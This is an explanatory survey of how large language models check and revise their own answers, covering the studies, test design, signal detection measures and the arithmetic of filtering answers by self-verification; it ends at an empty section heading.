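# Self-verification and self-correction by large language models: why confident wrong reasoning resists filtering

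## What it means for a model to check its own answers

Self-verification means asking a large language model to judge whether its own answer is correct, without giving it any outside information. In self-correction, the model then revises the answer. Researchers call self-correction intrinsic when nothing from outside, such as a test result, a web page or a person's comment, guides the revision. Both attract interest because language models write wrong answers in the same fluent, assured prose as right ones, so a reader often cannot tell them apart by style. If a model could identify its own mistakes, users could discard those answers and rely on the rest. Since about 2022, researchers have disagreed over how well this works.

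A small example helps. A car drives the first half of a 120-kilometre trip at 30 kilometres an hour and the second half at 60. What is its average speed over the whole trip? Suppose a model replies that the two halves are equally long, so the average speed is the mean of 30 and 60, which is 45. The reply reads well and its premise is true, but the answer is wrong. The first 60 kilometres take two hours and the other 60 take one, so the car needs three hours for 120 kilometres and averages 40. Someone now sends the question and the reply back to the model and asks whether the reply is correct. (Current models rarely miss a puzzle this old, but it is short enough to follow.)

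A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. If the software always picks the most probable token, the same question gives more or less the same answer every time. If it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, which researchers call sampling, repeated runs give different answers. Ten samples for the speed question might contain seven 40s and three 45s. Many models also write out their reasoning before the final answer. Each new token depends on all the text before it, so an early mistake, such as taking the mean of the two speeds, affects everything that follows.

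A model asked to check an answer continues the text by the same procedure it uses to write any other text. It has no separate checking mechanism, and it usually has no explicit indication of whether the answer is its own or someone else's.

### Verdict, discard, revision

People use the phrase "checking its work" for three different operations. In the first, the model gives a verdict on an answer, either "correct" or "incorrect" or a probability that the answer is right. In the second, a filter determines what the user sees by keeping some answers and dropping others based on a verdict or a score. The filter is often a line of ordinary software. In the third, revision, the model writes a new answer.

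Success at one of these does not guarantee success at another. The model may correctly judge that 45 is wrong, then give too much weight to the faster half when revising and arrive at 50. It may approve 45 but answer 40 when asked the question afresh. Or it may give 45 a 55 percent chance of being right, far below the 95 percent it gives most of its correct answers, and the filter may still keep it because the threshold is 50 percent. A higher threshold would have caught that error. Even a perfect filter can only remove the wrong answer, so the model would still need another way to reach 40.

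Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, measured verdict and revision separately. They asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, 7,227 trivia questions, then showed it each of its answers and asked for a yes-or-no verdict and a second answer. The model changed 97 percent of the wrong answers it had flagged as wrong and 27 percent of the wrong answers it had endorsed. The verdict therefore largely determined whether the model revised an answer, but it had little bearing on whether the revision was correct. Only about 28 to 40 percent of changed answers were right, whatever the verdict had been. Accuracy over the whole set rose from 75.5 to 79.2 percent, a modest gain given that about a quarter of the original answers were wrong.

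### Four outcomes and two errors

An answer is either correct or wrong, and the check either passes it or does not, which makes four possible outcomes. Kumaran and colleagues found that the model endorsed 98 percent of its correct answers and 68 percent of its wrong ones. If a filter had obeyed those verdicts, 1,000 answers would have divided roughly like this:

| | Verdict "correct", answer kept | Verdict "incorrect", answer discarded |
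|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 740 | 15 |
| Answer is wrong | 167 | 78 |

The 167 are false acceptances, wrong answers that the check passes, and the 15 are false rejections, correct answers that it rejects. A single accuracy figure would hide how much more often this model makes the first kind of error. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces what models know back to their training data, sorts verdicts into the same four cells, and one of its scores is the share of verdicts that match the truth. The verdicts in the table score 818 out of 1,000 on that measure, but a model that always answered "correct" would score 755.

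Whether false acceptances or false rejections matter more depends on how the answers are used. A false acceptance is worse for someone who will act on a single answer, because they will act on a wrong one. But when only one of fifty samples on a very hard problem is correct, rejecting that sample leaves no correct answer to choose.

### Is checking easier than solving?

Self-verification assumes that checking an answer is easier than finding it. If it were just as hard, a model that had failed at a problem would be unlikely to notice its mistake. Sudoku is the standard example of a task where checking is easier, and Wei opens *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* with it. Solving a puzzle can require trying many candidates against interlocking constraints, but a short program can check a finished grid by confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9 and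 that the printed digits are unchanged. Such a program is an external check, a test whose result does not depend on the model's own judgement.

Other tasks are no easier to check than to solve. Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. The speed question is like the addition, because the obvious way to test the answer of 45 is to work out how long the trip took, which is most of the solution. A checker that instead repeats the reasoning behind the 45 will accept it.

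The Sudoku argument also may not carry over to language models. It concerns an algorithm that performs all 27 inspections, but a model asked whether a grid is right can answer without performing them. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) argue in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* that if a model answers by something like approximate retrieval from its training text, the computational difficulty of the task should hardly affect its accuracy. This objection is probably weaker now that models write out long reasoning and can check a grid row by row, but it still applies when a model gives a verdict without doing the checks.

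For plain facts, experiments support the assumption that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, compare "What is the capital of France?" with "Is Paris the capital of France?" and call the difference in accuracy a generation-verification gap. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models could reliably confirm a fact before they could produce it. But after further training replaced an answer, the models gave the new answer when asked and still confirmed both the old answer and the new one.

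Long informal proofs are especially hard to check. Mathematicians leave out steps when writing for one another, so a checker has to decide whether each omission is routine or hides a gap. Filling a gap may be as difficult as solving the original problem, and a single fatal one invalidates the proof even if the rest is correct. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, gave frontier models 888 machine-written proofs that experts had already graded. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4 percent of the valid proofs, but also about 62 percent of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting was stricter, accepting about 27 percent of the invalid proofs but rejecting about 21 percent of the valid ones. The researchers deliberately kept plausible proofs on which an automatic checker had given inconsistent verdicts, so error rates on everyday proofs should be lower.

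*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a contrasting result. Three models graded their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems step by step, and their agreement with human annotators was higher than the share of steps they had got right. Approving every step would have produced agreement equal to that share, so the models must have flagged more incorrect steps than correct ones. A model that judges most steps correctly can still misjudge a whole proof, however, because it may miss the one error that matters in a forty-step argument.

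### Early history

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, set the pattern for much of the later work. They had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its proposed answer with two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". They scored the answer by the probability the model assigned to the first option, which they called P(True). They tested this on trivia, word prediction, arithmetic, school mathematics and programming, with models of up to 52 billion parameters. Answers with P(True) above one half were far more likely to be correct than answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size, which they took as a sign that checking improves faster than answering.

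The paper also reported that P(True) was poorly calibrated unless the prompt included worked examples. Without them, it did not match the actual share of correct answers and tended to sit near 50 percent. Models had more trouble judging their own samples than samples from smaller models. Showing a model five of its samples before it judged one of them improved the scores on short answers, but helped less with code and written-out mathematics.

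A year later, *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had models revise their answers as well as judge them. A single model writes an answer, writes feedback on it and uses the feedback to rewrite it, repeating this for up to four rounds or until the feedback indicates it should stop. This loop raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks. When GPT-4 had to write a sentence using up to thirty prescribed concepts, its score rose from 15 to 45. Mathematics was the exception. GPT-4 rose only from 92.9 to 93.1 percent, and GPT-3.5's score did not change. The paper attributed this to the feedback, since ChatGPT responded that everything looked good for 94 percent of mathematical answers. When an outside source told the model that its answer was wrong, the gains rose to more than 5 points, so the models could correct some of their errors but seldom detected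 them.

*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) found that a model criticising its own plans did worse than the same model paired with a reliable external checker. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported that accuracy on reasoning problems tended to fall after intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answers without external feedback. Stechly and colleagues then tested the parts of the process separately, using GPT-4 on arithmetic puzzles, graph colouring and planning. In almost all of these domains, self-critique made the results worse, largely because the model kept rejecting valid solutions. A sound external checker made them much better, and most of that improvement remained when the researchers removed the criticism and just repeated the original question until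 the checker passed an answer.

### Where models check themselves now

Developers now use self-checking most directly to choose among several sampled answers to the same problem. Coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct, is much higher than accuracy on a single try. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, report that on Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of agent tasks, going from one attempt to five raises coverage by 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Claude Fable 5.1. Users benefit from that gain only if they can tell which attempt succeeded. In the paper's own experiments, two much smaller models each produced 128 candidates per problem and scored them in random groups of four. Selection accuracy improved with more scoring, then levelled off at an average of 14.3 points below the candidates'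 coverage.

Models also screen text that they or their successors will be trained on. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) found that training a model on its own unfiltered solutions can make it worse, whereas first filtering them by strict self-verification brought improvements in several domains. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), the model writes both a question and its answer, and keeps the pair only if it reaches the same answer when it solves the question in a fresh context. It uses a fresh context because a model writing both in one pass can attach a confident answer to a muddled question. *CoVerRL* (2026) takes the most frequent of many sampled answers as a provisional label, then has the model examine the reasoning behind it. This is meant to catch self-consistent errors, which are wrong answers that the model repeats often enough to win a majority vote. Accepting a wrong answer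 does more lasting damage here than in a chat window, because a model is then trained on the mistake.

Models rely most on self-checking in long research runs. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes agents that prove research-level results and work alongside an agent that verifies them. Aletheia, another such system, drafts, checks and revises proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) warns that agents of this type are prone to subtle logical gaps when they assess their own long arguments. *QED* (2026) describes a system that has proved original results in five research projects. The system keeps the prover and the verifier in separate contexts because a shared context led to circular reasoning.

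Human review is scarce at this level. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI published its attempts at ten research problems and noted that correctness was hard to establish without experts. In October 2026 the company released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central statement about which problems are hard even to approximate. Some came with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that people had so far understood hardly any of the proofs. A person or a model still had to read the written proofs of the results that had no certificate.

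## Designing a test of self-checking

To measure how well a model checks its answers, researchers need questions whose correct answers they already know. In the usual design, the model answers the questions, the researchers grade its answers against a key, and the model then judges the same answers without seeing the key or the grades. Suppose a model answers 200 questions, gets 50 wrong, and later accepts 30 of those 50 as correct. Its false acceptance rate is 60 percent. The same model might score 30 or 80 percent with a different prompt or different questions, so the rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the test was designed.

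### The answer key

Errors in the answer key distort this test more than they would an ordinary exam. Suppose the key is wrong on 10 of the 200 questions, and the model answers 8 of those 10 correctly. Those eight are among the 50 answers graded wrong, so a 5 percent error rate in the key makes 16 percent of the supposed mistakes spurious. If the model rightly accepts all eight, its real false acceptance rate is 22 out of 42, or 52 percent. The problem gets worse as models improve, because a strong model makes few real mistakes, so errors in the key account for a larger share of the answers graded wrong.

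Audits of two leading benchmarks found error rates far above 5 percent. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from many disciplines. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had specialists review every item, with solutions by several models as supporting evidence. They passed 668 items unchanged, repaired 1,143 (some only in the explanatory solution) and left 689 as uncertain. One medical answer key had put the cause of a complete eye-muscle nerve palsy in the wrong part of the brainstem. On the text-only items whose question or answer they corrected, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14 to 52 percent, and its calibration error, the mismatch between stated confidence and accuracy, fell from 63 to 28. Much of its apparent overconfidence on those items therefore came from errors in the test. The audit probably caught more wrong keys that lowered models' scores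 than wrong keys that raised them, since an item could be reviewed again if several strong models failed it.

FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, has a similar history. Epoch AI, the research group behind it, at first reported errors in about 1 in 20 problems, based on second reviews of a random sample. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. After human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). That is an error rate of 42 percent. All models scored higher on the corrected version, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that their ranking stayed much the same. A ranking can survive a bad answer key because every model loses points on the same problems, but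 those errors would still distort a false acceptance rate.

Free-form answers need a grader as well as an answer key, because "1/2" and "0.5" are the same answer. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, had three models compare each short answer with the reference when the two did not match exactly. He excluded models from the same company as the model being tested, and dropped questions on which the three graders disagreed.

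### Where the wrong answers come from

The most realistic wrong answers are the model's own errors on the test questions. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, collected such errors from six open models on questions about medical images. They showed each answer, unchanged, to the same model in a fresh context. On average the models accepted 71.0 percent of their wrong answers. However, researchers cannot choose the number or kind of errors they collect this way, and a strong model may make too few.

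Planting errors on purpose ensures that a test has enough of them. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical writing and presentation scripts, so he knew how many there were to find. But a planted error may clash with the text around it, and the model had no tendency to make it, so results from planted errors probably overstate the checker's ability. Some tests, such as Self-Correction Bench, instead plant identical errors in the model's own output and in text from outside to compare how the model handles them.

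To test whether a model is lenient towards itself, researchers need to compare how it judges its own answers and those of other models, but some models' errors are harder to spot. In *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all spotted errors more easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. A strong model that misses more of its own errors than of other models' errors may just make subtler ones. Jin and colleagues accounted for this by having six models each judge the wrong answers of all six. They then used a regression to estimate how lenient each judge was overall, how convincing each model's errors were overall, and whether judges were still more lenient towards their own answers after accounting for both.

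Answers from a model's predecessor are a useful middle case between the model's own answers and those of an unrelated model. The two models share much of their training, but the predecessor makes some errors that the newer model does not. If the newer model accepts the predecessor's wrong answers as often as its own, the cause is more likely to be shared habits than authorship.

A careless analysis can also mistake a judge's inability to solve a problem for favouritism. The judge may well pick the wrong answer whoever wrote it, but the analysis counts this as favouritism when that answer is the judge's own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) applied a sanity check to earlier measurements of self-preference. For Qwen 2.5 32B on competition mathematics, the measured self-preference fell from 46.6 to 8.3 percent, and for Llama 3.1 8B it fell below zero.

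### What the checker sees

A prompt can tell the model that it wrote the answer, hide the author, or imply authorship through the layout of the conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, compared these options on code patches that models had written for real software projects. When the user presented the patches in a fresh context, the model rated a patch that passed its tests above one that failed in about 99 percent of pairs. This fell to 92 percent when the user asked for the rating later in the same conversation, and to 89 percent when the model wrote and rated the patch in one response. Telling the model that it had written the patch made little difference. The effect was also much weaker for stored patches by other authors, so a test built from those would have missed most of it.

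Not every experiment finds that authorship matters. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) had models decide, in the same conversation where they had written a draft, whether to accept a correction known to be good, and had fresh models make the same decision about the same drafts. The original writers rejected 15.3 percent of the corrections and the fresh models 20.4 percent, a difference well within chance. In an earlier round, models accepted only about 44 percent of good corrections, which could have been mistaken for stubbornness. The rate rose to 84 percent once each draft came with exactly one good correction, and the researchers attributed the earlier refusals to redundancy among the options.

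The right choice depends on what the result is for. If the goal is to learn how well a coding agent reviews its work at the end of a session, the test should take place in that session. A test of the ability to judge without the conversation's influence should use a fresh context, without revealing who wrote the work.

The checker can also see either the final answer alone or the answer with its reasoning, and *LUMOS* has a prompt for each. Reasoning gives the model more to inspect, but it can also lead the model to repeat the same mistake, as the argument for 45 kilometres an hour would. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) predicts that the checker will reject more correct work when the trace is longer, because a longer trace contains more claims it cannot confirm, but that it will be no better or worse at telling correct work from incorrect work.

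### Ways of asking

A yes-or-no question is the simplest format, and a filter can use the answer directly. But how much doubt leads to a "no" then depends on the model. If the model instead gives a number from 0 to 100, the researcher can set the cutoff and try every threshold afterwards on the same data.

Asking the model to pick the best of several answers removes the threshold, since the model must choose one even if all are wrong. The order of the answers then affects the choice, so researchers usually present each pair in both orders and exclude the cases where the choice changes. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) excluded these ambiguous decisions, so each judge was evaluated on a slightly different set of pairs. Weaker models made more ambiguous decisions, so excluding those decisions improves their apparent performance the most.

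A stricter task is to locate the faulty step in a solution. On a yes-or-no test, a model can call a solution wrong for a bad reason and still get credit, but here it has to find the actual mistake. This requires experts to label every step. Step-level scores also need to cover both correct and incorrect steps. In *Hard2Verify*, Claude Sonnet 4 approved nearly all the correct steps, but only because it marked almost every step as correct.

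### Games that reward knowing

A model asked how sure it is in any of these ways may write what a typical person would say about that kind of question, regardless of its own chance of being right. Ackerman therefore adapted experiments in which animals can skip a trial when they are uncertain.

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, the model first sees 50 questions with its own earlier answers and the results of a simulated teammate. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming for the highest team score. The model never has to report its confidence. If it has a usable internal signal of uncertainty, it should pass on the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman had already tested the model on the new questions, so he could compare each decision with whether its earlier answer was right. He then controlled for visible features such as topic, length and rated difficulty.

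Across 17 models and four question sets, the remaining correlation never exceeded about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. It reached nearly 0.5 when correctness was replaced with how evenly the model had spread its probability over the options, a more direct measure of its uncertainty. The models often relied on surface cues, which were sometimes misleading. For example, several delegated more when a question asked for a number, although they were better than average at those questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better partner would have achieved alone.

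A model can have the signal and still get a poor team score. In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same experiments, Grok 3 delegated far too often and GPT-4.1 too rarely. Either habit lowers the score even if the model delegates the right questions first. The game still seems to be a better test than simply asking the model how confident it is. In most comparisons, delegation decisions followed the model's measured uncertainty more closely than stated confidence did, and followed surface cues less closely.

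The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. Researchers repeat a question the model has already answered, without showing it that answer, and tell it that the answer was wrong and that it must choose a different one. They say this even when the earlier answer was right. To comply, the model has to work out what it would have answered and avoid it. Since any change of wording alters some answers, researchers also run a control version in which they tell the model that its response was "lost in transmission". A model that changes 10 percent of its answers in the control and 50 percent in the game scores 0.44, because the increase is 40 percentage points out of a possible 90.

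The best models reached about half of the possible change. A model could also score well by guessing at random, picking an implausible option or answering more erratically, so Ackerman checked for signs of each strategy. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had scores on both multiple-choice sets that none of these strategies explained. The newest model in either game dates from August 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. The designs would still work unchanged.

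### From verdicts to numbers

Suppose that on the 200 questions, the model accepts 135 of its 150 correct answers and 30 of its 50 wrong ones. The researchers then tell it to accept an answer only if it finds no possible objection.

| | Ordinary prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 135 of 150 (90%) | 105 of 150 (70%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 30 of 50 (60%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
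| Verdicts that match the key | 155 of 200 (78%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| d′ | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Criterion | −0.77 | 0.00 |

False acceptance has halved, but the model has hardly become better at telling right from wrong. It now labels both correct and wrong answers "incorrect" more often. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell answers apart from the tendency to reject them. It assumes that each answer gives the judge some amount of evidence, higher on average for correct answers, and that the judge accepts an answer when the evidence is above a cut-off. The sensitivity d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the average evidence for correct and wrong answers, in standard deviations. The criterion is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages.

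Sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) both follow from H, the share of correct answers accepted, and F, the share of wrong answers accepted. The formulas in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) are d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For the ordinary prompt, H is 0.90 and F is 0.60, so d′ = 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 and c = −½ (1.28 + 0.25) = −0.77. A negative criterion here means a leaning towards "correct", but in *Beyond Accuracy* it means a leaning towards rejection, because the signal there is a flaw.

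Kumaran and colleagues reported a d′ of 1.67 and a criterion of −1.34 for Gemma 3 27B on its own trivia answers. When they replaced its answers with foils, d′ rose to 2.57 for the most plausible foils and 5.08 for unrelated ones, and the model's bias towards "correct" weakened. The gap shows how much a test with easy foils can overstate a model's ability to catch its own errors. *LLMs as Signal Detectors (2026)* cautions that a language model generates the answer it then evaluates, whereas in a hearing test the experimenter supplies the sounds. If a model stops making easy mistakes, only hard ones are left to detect, so its d′ can fall even though its judgement is as good as before.

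The usual measure of discrimination for numerical scores is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For example, if three correct answers have confidence scores of 95, 90 and 60, and two wrong ones have scores of 80 and 50, the correct answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

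Expected calibration error measures how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Researchers group the answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose the model gives 120 of its 200 answers a confidence of 95 percent and gets 96 of them right. Its accuracy on those answers is 80 percent, so the gap is 15 points. It gives the other 80 a confidence of 70 percent and gets 54 right, a gap of 2.5 points. The weighted average is 10 points, or 0.10.

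Good calibration does not imply good discrimination. A model that is right 75 percent of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 75 percent has no calibration error, but its AUROC is 0.5, so a filter could not use its scores to separate right answers from wrong ones. In the Gemma experiment, stated confidence had a lower calibration error than the probabilities of the answer's tokens (0.13 against 0.20) but a slightly lower AUROC (0.74 against 0.76). AUROC matters more for a filter with an adjustable threshold, while calibration matters more for a reader who sees only "90 percent sure".

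### Controls

Checking uses extra computation, which can improve results by itself. A model that answers, criticises and rewrites uses three calls, so a fair comparison is another method that uses three calls, such as a majority vote over three separate answers. Song found that a review in a fresh session caught planted errors better than a repeated review in the original session, scoring 28.6 percent against 21.7 percent on F1, a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1 percent, and chance could explain the small gap between that and the fresh session. The first version of his study reported a clear advantage for the fresh session over the single review, but that result came from one run and disappeared when he averaged several.

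The checking process must not use the answer key. Some early studies of self-correction used the key to stop revision as soon as an answer was right, an advantage that Huang and colleagues removed in their own tests. If a model got 150 of 200 four-option questions right and the key limited revision to the 50 wrong answers, picking at random among the three remaining options would gain it about 17 correct answers. Its accuracy would rise from 75 to 83 percent without any judgement. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a critical survey, found this flaw in several studies. In others, including the original Self-Refine experiments, it found that the first prompts were so weak that revision could easily improve the answers.

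A test should also control for wording, because a single prompt may happen to suit one condition. Khullar and colleagues tried several phrasings for their fresh-context condition, including "judge this fairly", and saw only minor changes. In the Second Chance Game, a more forceful instruction raised the share of changed answers by 3.0 points on one question set and 4.4 on the other. Effects of that size matter when the difference under study is only a few points.

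Most tests also need more wrong answers than their designers expect. The 60 percent false acceptance rate in the worked example is based on only the 50 wrong answers out of 200. Its standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 50, about 0.07, so the 95 percent interval is about 14 points either way, from 46 to 74 percent. Narrowing that to 5 points either way would take about 370 wrong answers, or nearly 1,500 questions at the same accuracy. Comparing two prompts takes fewer wrong answers if both are tested on the same ones, because differences in difficulty largely cancel out.

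## What a filter removes and what it costs

The accuracy of the answers that pass a check depends on the share of wrong answers it accepts (the false acceptance rate), the share of correct answers it accepts, and the base rate, meaning the share of answers that were correct before filtering. A user therefore cannot judge how much to trust an answer that has passed from the false acceptance rate alone. For example, a check that accepts 60 percent of wrong answers does little harm if the model is nearly always right, but is almost useless if the model is nearly always wrong.

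### The filtering formula

Let p be the base rate, t the share of correct answers that the check accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts (the H and F of signal detection theory). Out of 1,000 answers, 1,000p are correct and the filter keeps 1,000pt of them. The other 1,000(1 − p) are wrong, and the filter keeps 1,000(1 − p)f of those. The share of kept answers that are correct is therefore

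pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The relation is simpler in odds, the number of correct answers for each wrong one:

odds after filtering = odds before filtering × t/f.

A check that accepts every answer has a t/f of 1 and leaves the proportion of correct answers unchanged. The same is true, on average, of a check that rejects answers at random, however many it rejects.

Kumaran and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B on its own trivia answers, 75.5 percent of which were correct. The check passed 98 percent of the correct answers (t) and 68 percent of the wrong ones (f). It therefore multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.68, or 1.44, raising them from 3.08 correct answers per wrong one to 4.44. Accuracy among the answers that pass is about 82 percent, so more than one in six of them is still wrong.

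Now suppose the questions are so hard that only 10 percent of the answers are correct, and that t and f stay the same. About 14 percent of the answers that pass the check are then correct. To raise that to 90 percent, t/f would have to be 81. If the check still accepted 98 percent of correct answers, it could accept only about 1.2 percent of wrong ones. At the trivia base rate, it could accept about 34 percent of wrong answers and still reach 90 percent.

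The gain from filtering, in percentage points, is p(1 − p)(t − f) / (pt + (1 − p)f). With Gemma's rates, it peaks at about 9 points, when a little under half of the answers are correct. It is 0.3 points at a base rate of 99 percent, where there are hardly any errors to remove. At 10 percent it is under 4 points, and most of the output is still wrong. The difference t − f is called Youden's index. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula containing the same index for how far a filtered system falls short of the best attainable result.

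*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) calls the gain from filtering "verifier gain" and measures it in 37 open models on nine benchmarks. The gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers, and models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from checking themselves.

The example with hard questions assumes that t and f stay fixed as the questions change, but they often vary. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) analysed public data in which eight language models judged answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Both acceptance rates varied with question difficulty. When t and f were averaged over the whole set, the predicted benefit of extra judging was about twice the real one. Rates measured on one set of questions are therefore only a rough guide to the rates on another.

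### The price of a strict filter

Gemma's check loses few correct answers because it rejects few answers. Wang and Zhu (2026) describe the opposite problem in *The Detection—Extraction Gap*. They had open reasoning models from two families solve mathematics and science questions, then cut each written solution at nine points. The model continued eight times from each cut, and the cut's score was the share of continuations that reached the right answer. In 2,912 cases, at least one cut scored 75 percent or higher. Wang and Zhu classed 2,849 of these cases as correct and the other 63 as wrong because all four complete solutions to the problem had failed.

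In correct cases the scores were usually high from the first cut and stayed fairly steady, while in wrong cases they started low, rose and fell several times, and peaked late. Wang and Zhu tried three filters based on this difference. The table converts their percentages into approximate counts.

| Rule for discarding a case | Wrong removed (of 63) | Correct lost (of 2,849) | t/f | Wrong share of what remains |
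|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.2% |
| Scores vary widely and fall at least three times | 34 | 274 | 2.0 | 1.1% |
| Score at the first cut is below 50% | 47 | 308 | 3.5 | 0.6% |
| Score falls more than twice | 59 | 1,111 | 10.0 | 0.2% |

The strictest rule removes 93.9 percent of the wrong answers and 39.0 percent of the correct ones, so it removes about 19 correct answers for each wrong one. This ratio is highest for the last few errors. Compared with the rule based on the first cut, the strictest rule removes 12 more wrong answers and about 800 more correct ones, or 67 for each extra error.

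These figures illustrate the trade-off better than they predict how such a filter would perform in use. Wang and Zhu describe the 63 cases as consistent agreement on a wrong answer, but their formula counts correct continuations. A user without an answer key could only count continuations that agree with one another. Agreement also separated solvable problems from failed ones much less clearly on a small sample of the harder science questions than in mathematics.

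Whether a filter is worth using depends on what happens to the answers it rejects. If they are lost, the strictest rule is better than no filter only when a wrong answer does more than 19 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. That might be true of a drug dose that nobody will check, but it is unlikely for a trivia question. Gemma's lenient check loses about 15 correct answers for every 78 wrong ones it removes, so by the same reasoning it is worth using even if a wrong answer does only a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good.

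A false rejection does less harm when there is a fallback. Wang and Zhu use their filters to decide whether a model can stop reasoning early. A rejected case goes on to a full solution, so a false rejection uses more computing time, but the answer may still be right. They still consider the strictest rule too aggressive for general use and recommend the one that rejects 9.6 percent of correct cases. A developer collecting training data can also tolerate many false rejections if new samples are easy to generate. But the filter may mostly discard solutions to hard problems, which would leave data with fewer errors but easier problems.

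With only one attempt and no fallback, a filter cannot increase the number of problems solved, because it can only withhold answers, some of which will be correct. Iyengar shows this with a coding agent that repaired faults in real software projects and a language model that estimated how likely each repair was to be correct. Submitting every first attempt solved 32.5 percent of the problems. Submitting only those rated at 50 percent or higher solved 25.1 percent, so the filter discarded almost a quarter of the correct repairs. The benchmark counts a withheld repair as a failure, so its score gives no credit for stopping faulty repairs, though a software team might value that.

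### Moving the threshold

A yes-or-no check has a single t and a single f. If the check gives a score, the user can choose among many pairs of values by moving the threshold. The ROC curve plots t against f for every possible threshold, and the area under it is the AUROC. At the lowest threshold everything passes, so t and f are both 1. As the threshold rises, both fall, until nothing passes and both are 0. Raising the threshold therefore reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

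The ordinary and strict prompts in the earlier 200-question example are two points on almost the same curve. Of the answers kept, 82 percent were correct with the ordinary prompt and 88 percent with the strict one. The strict prompt accepted 15 fewer wrong answers but rejected 30 more correct ones.

A check with better discrimination has a different curve, closer to the corner where t is 1 and f is 0, so it can achieve combinations of t and f that no threshold on the old curve can. For example, with a d′ of 2 instead of about 1, it could accept the same 135 correct answers as the ordinary prompt but only about 12 wrong ones instead of 30. It would keep more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than the strict prompt, and 92 percent of the answers it kept would be correct.

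There is also a limit to how much a higher threshold can improve accuracy. Suppose a model gives a score of 100 percent to 60 percent of its correct answers and 20 percent of its wrong ones. No threshold can separate answers with identical scores, so the strictest possible filter has a t/f of 3. It can raise accuracy from a base rate of 75 percent to at most 90 percent. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result for a single question. As the threshold rises, accuracy approaches a limit that depends only on the base rate and the slope of the ROC curve at its strict end. The limit is 100 percent only if some correct answers score higher than every wrong one, or if the slope there is infinitely steep. Wrong answers with top scores are the ones that affect this limit, because a higher threshold removes the others.

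Systems that submit the highest-scoring answer depend entirely on this end of the curve. Iyengar tested Weaver, which combines the scores of a set of weaker checkers. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, picking the highest-scoring answer was right 86 to 93 percent of the time, against about 81 percent for choosing among answers that a language-model judge had accepted. On GPQA it was right only about 43 percent of the time, against 46 to 49 percent for a single judge call.

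### Trying again until an answer passes

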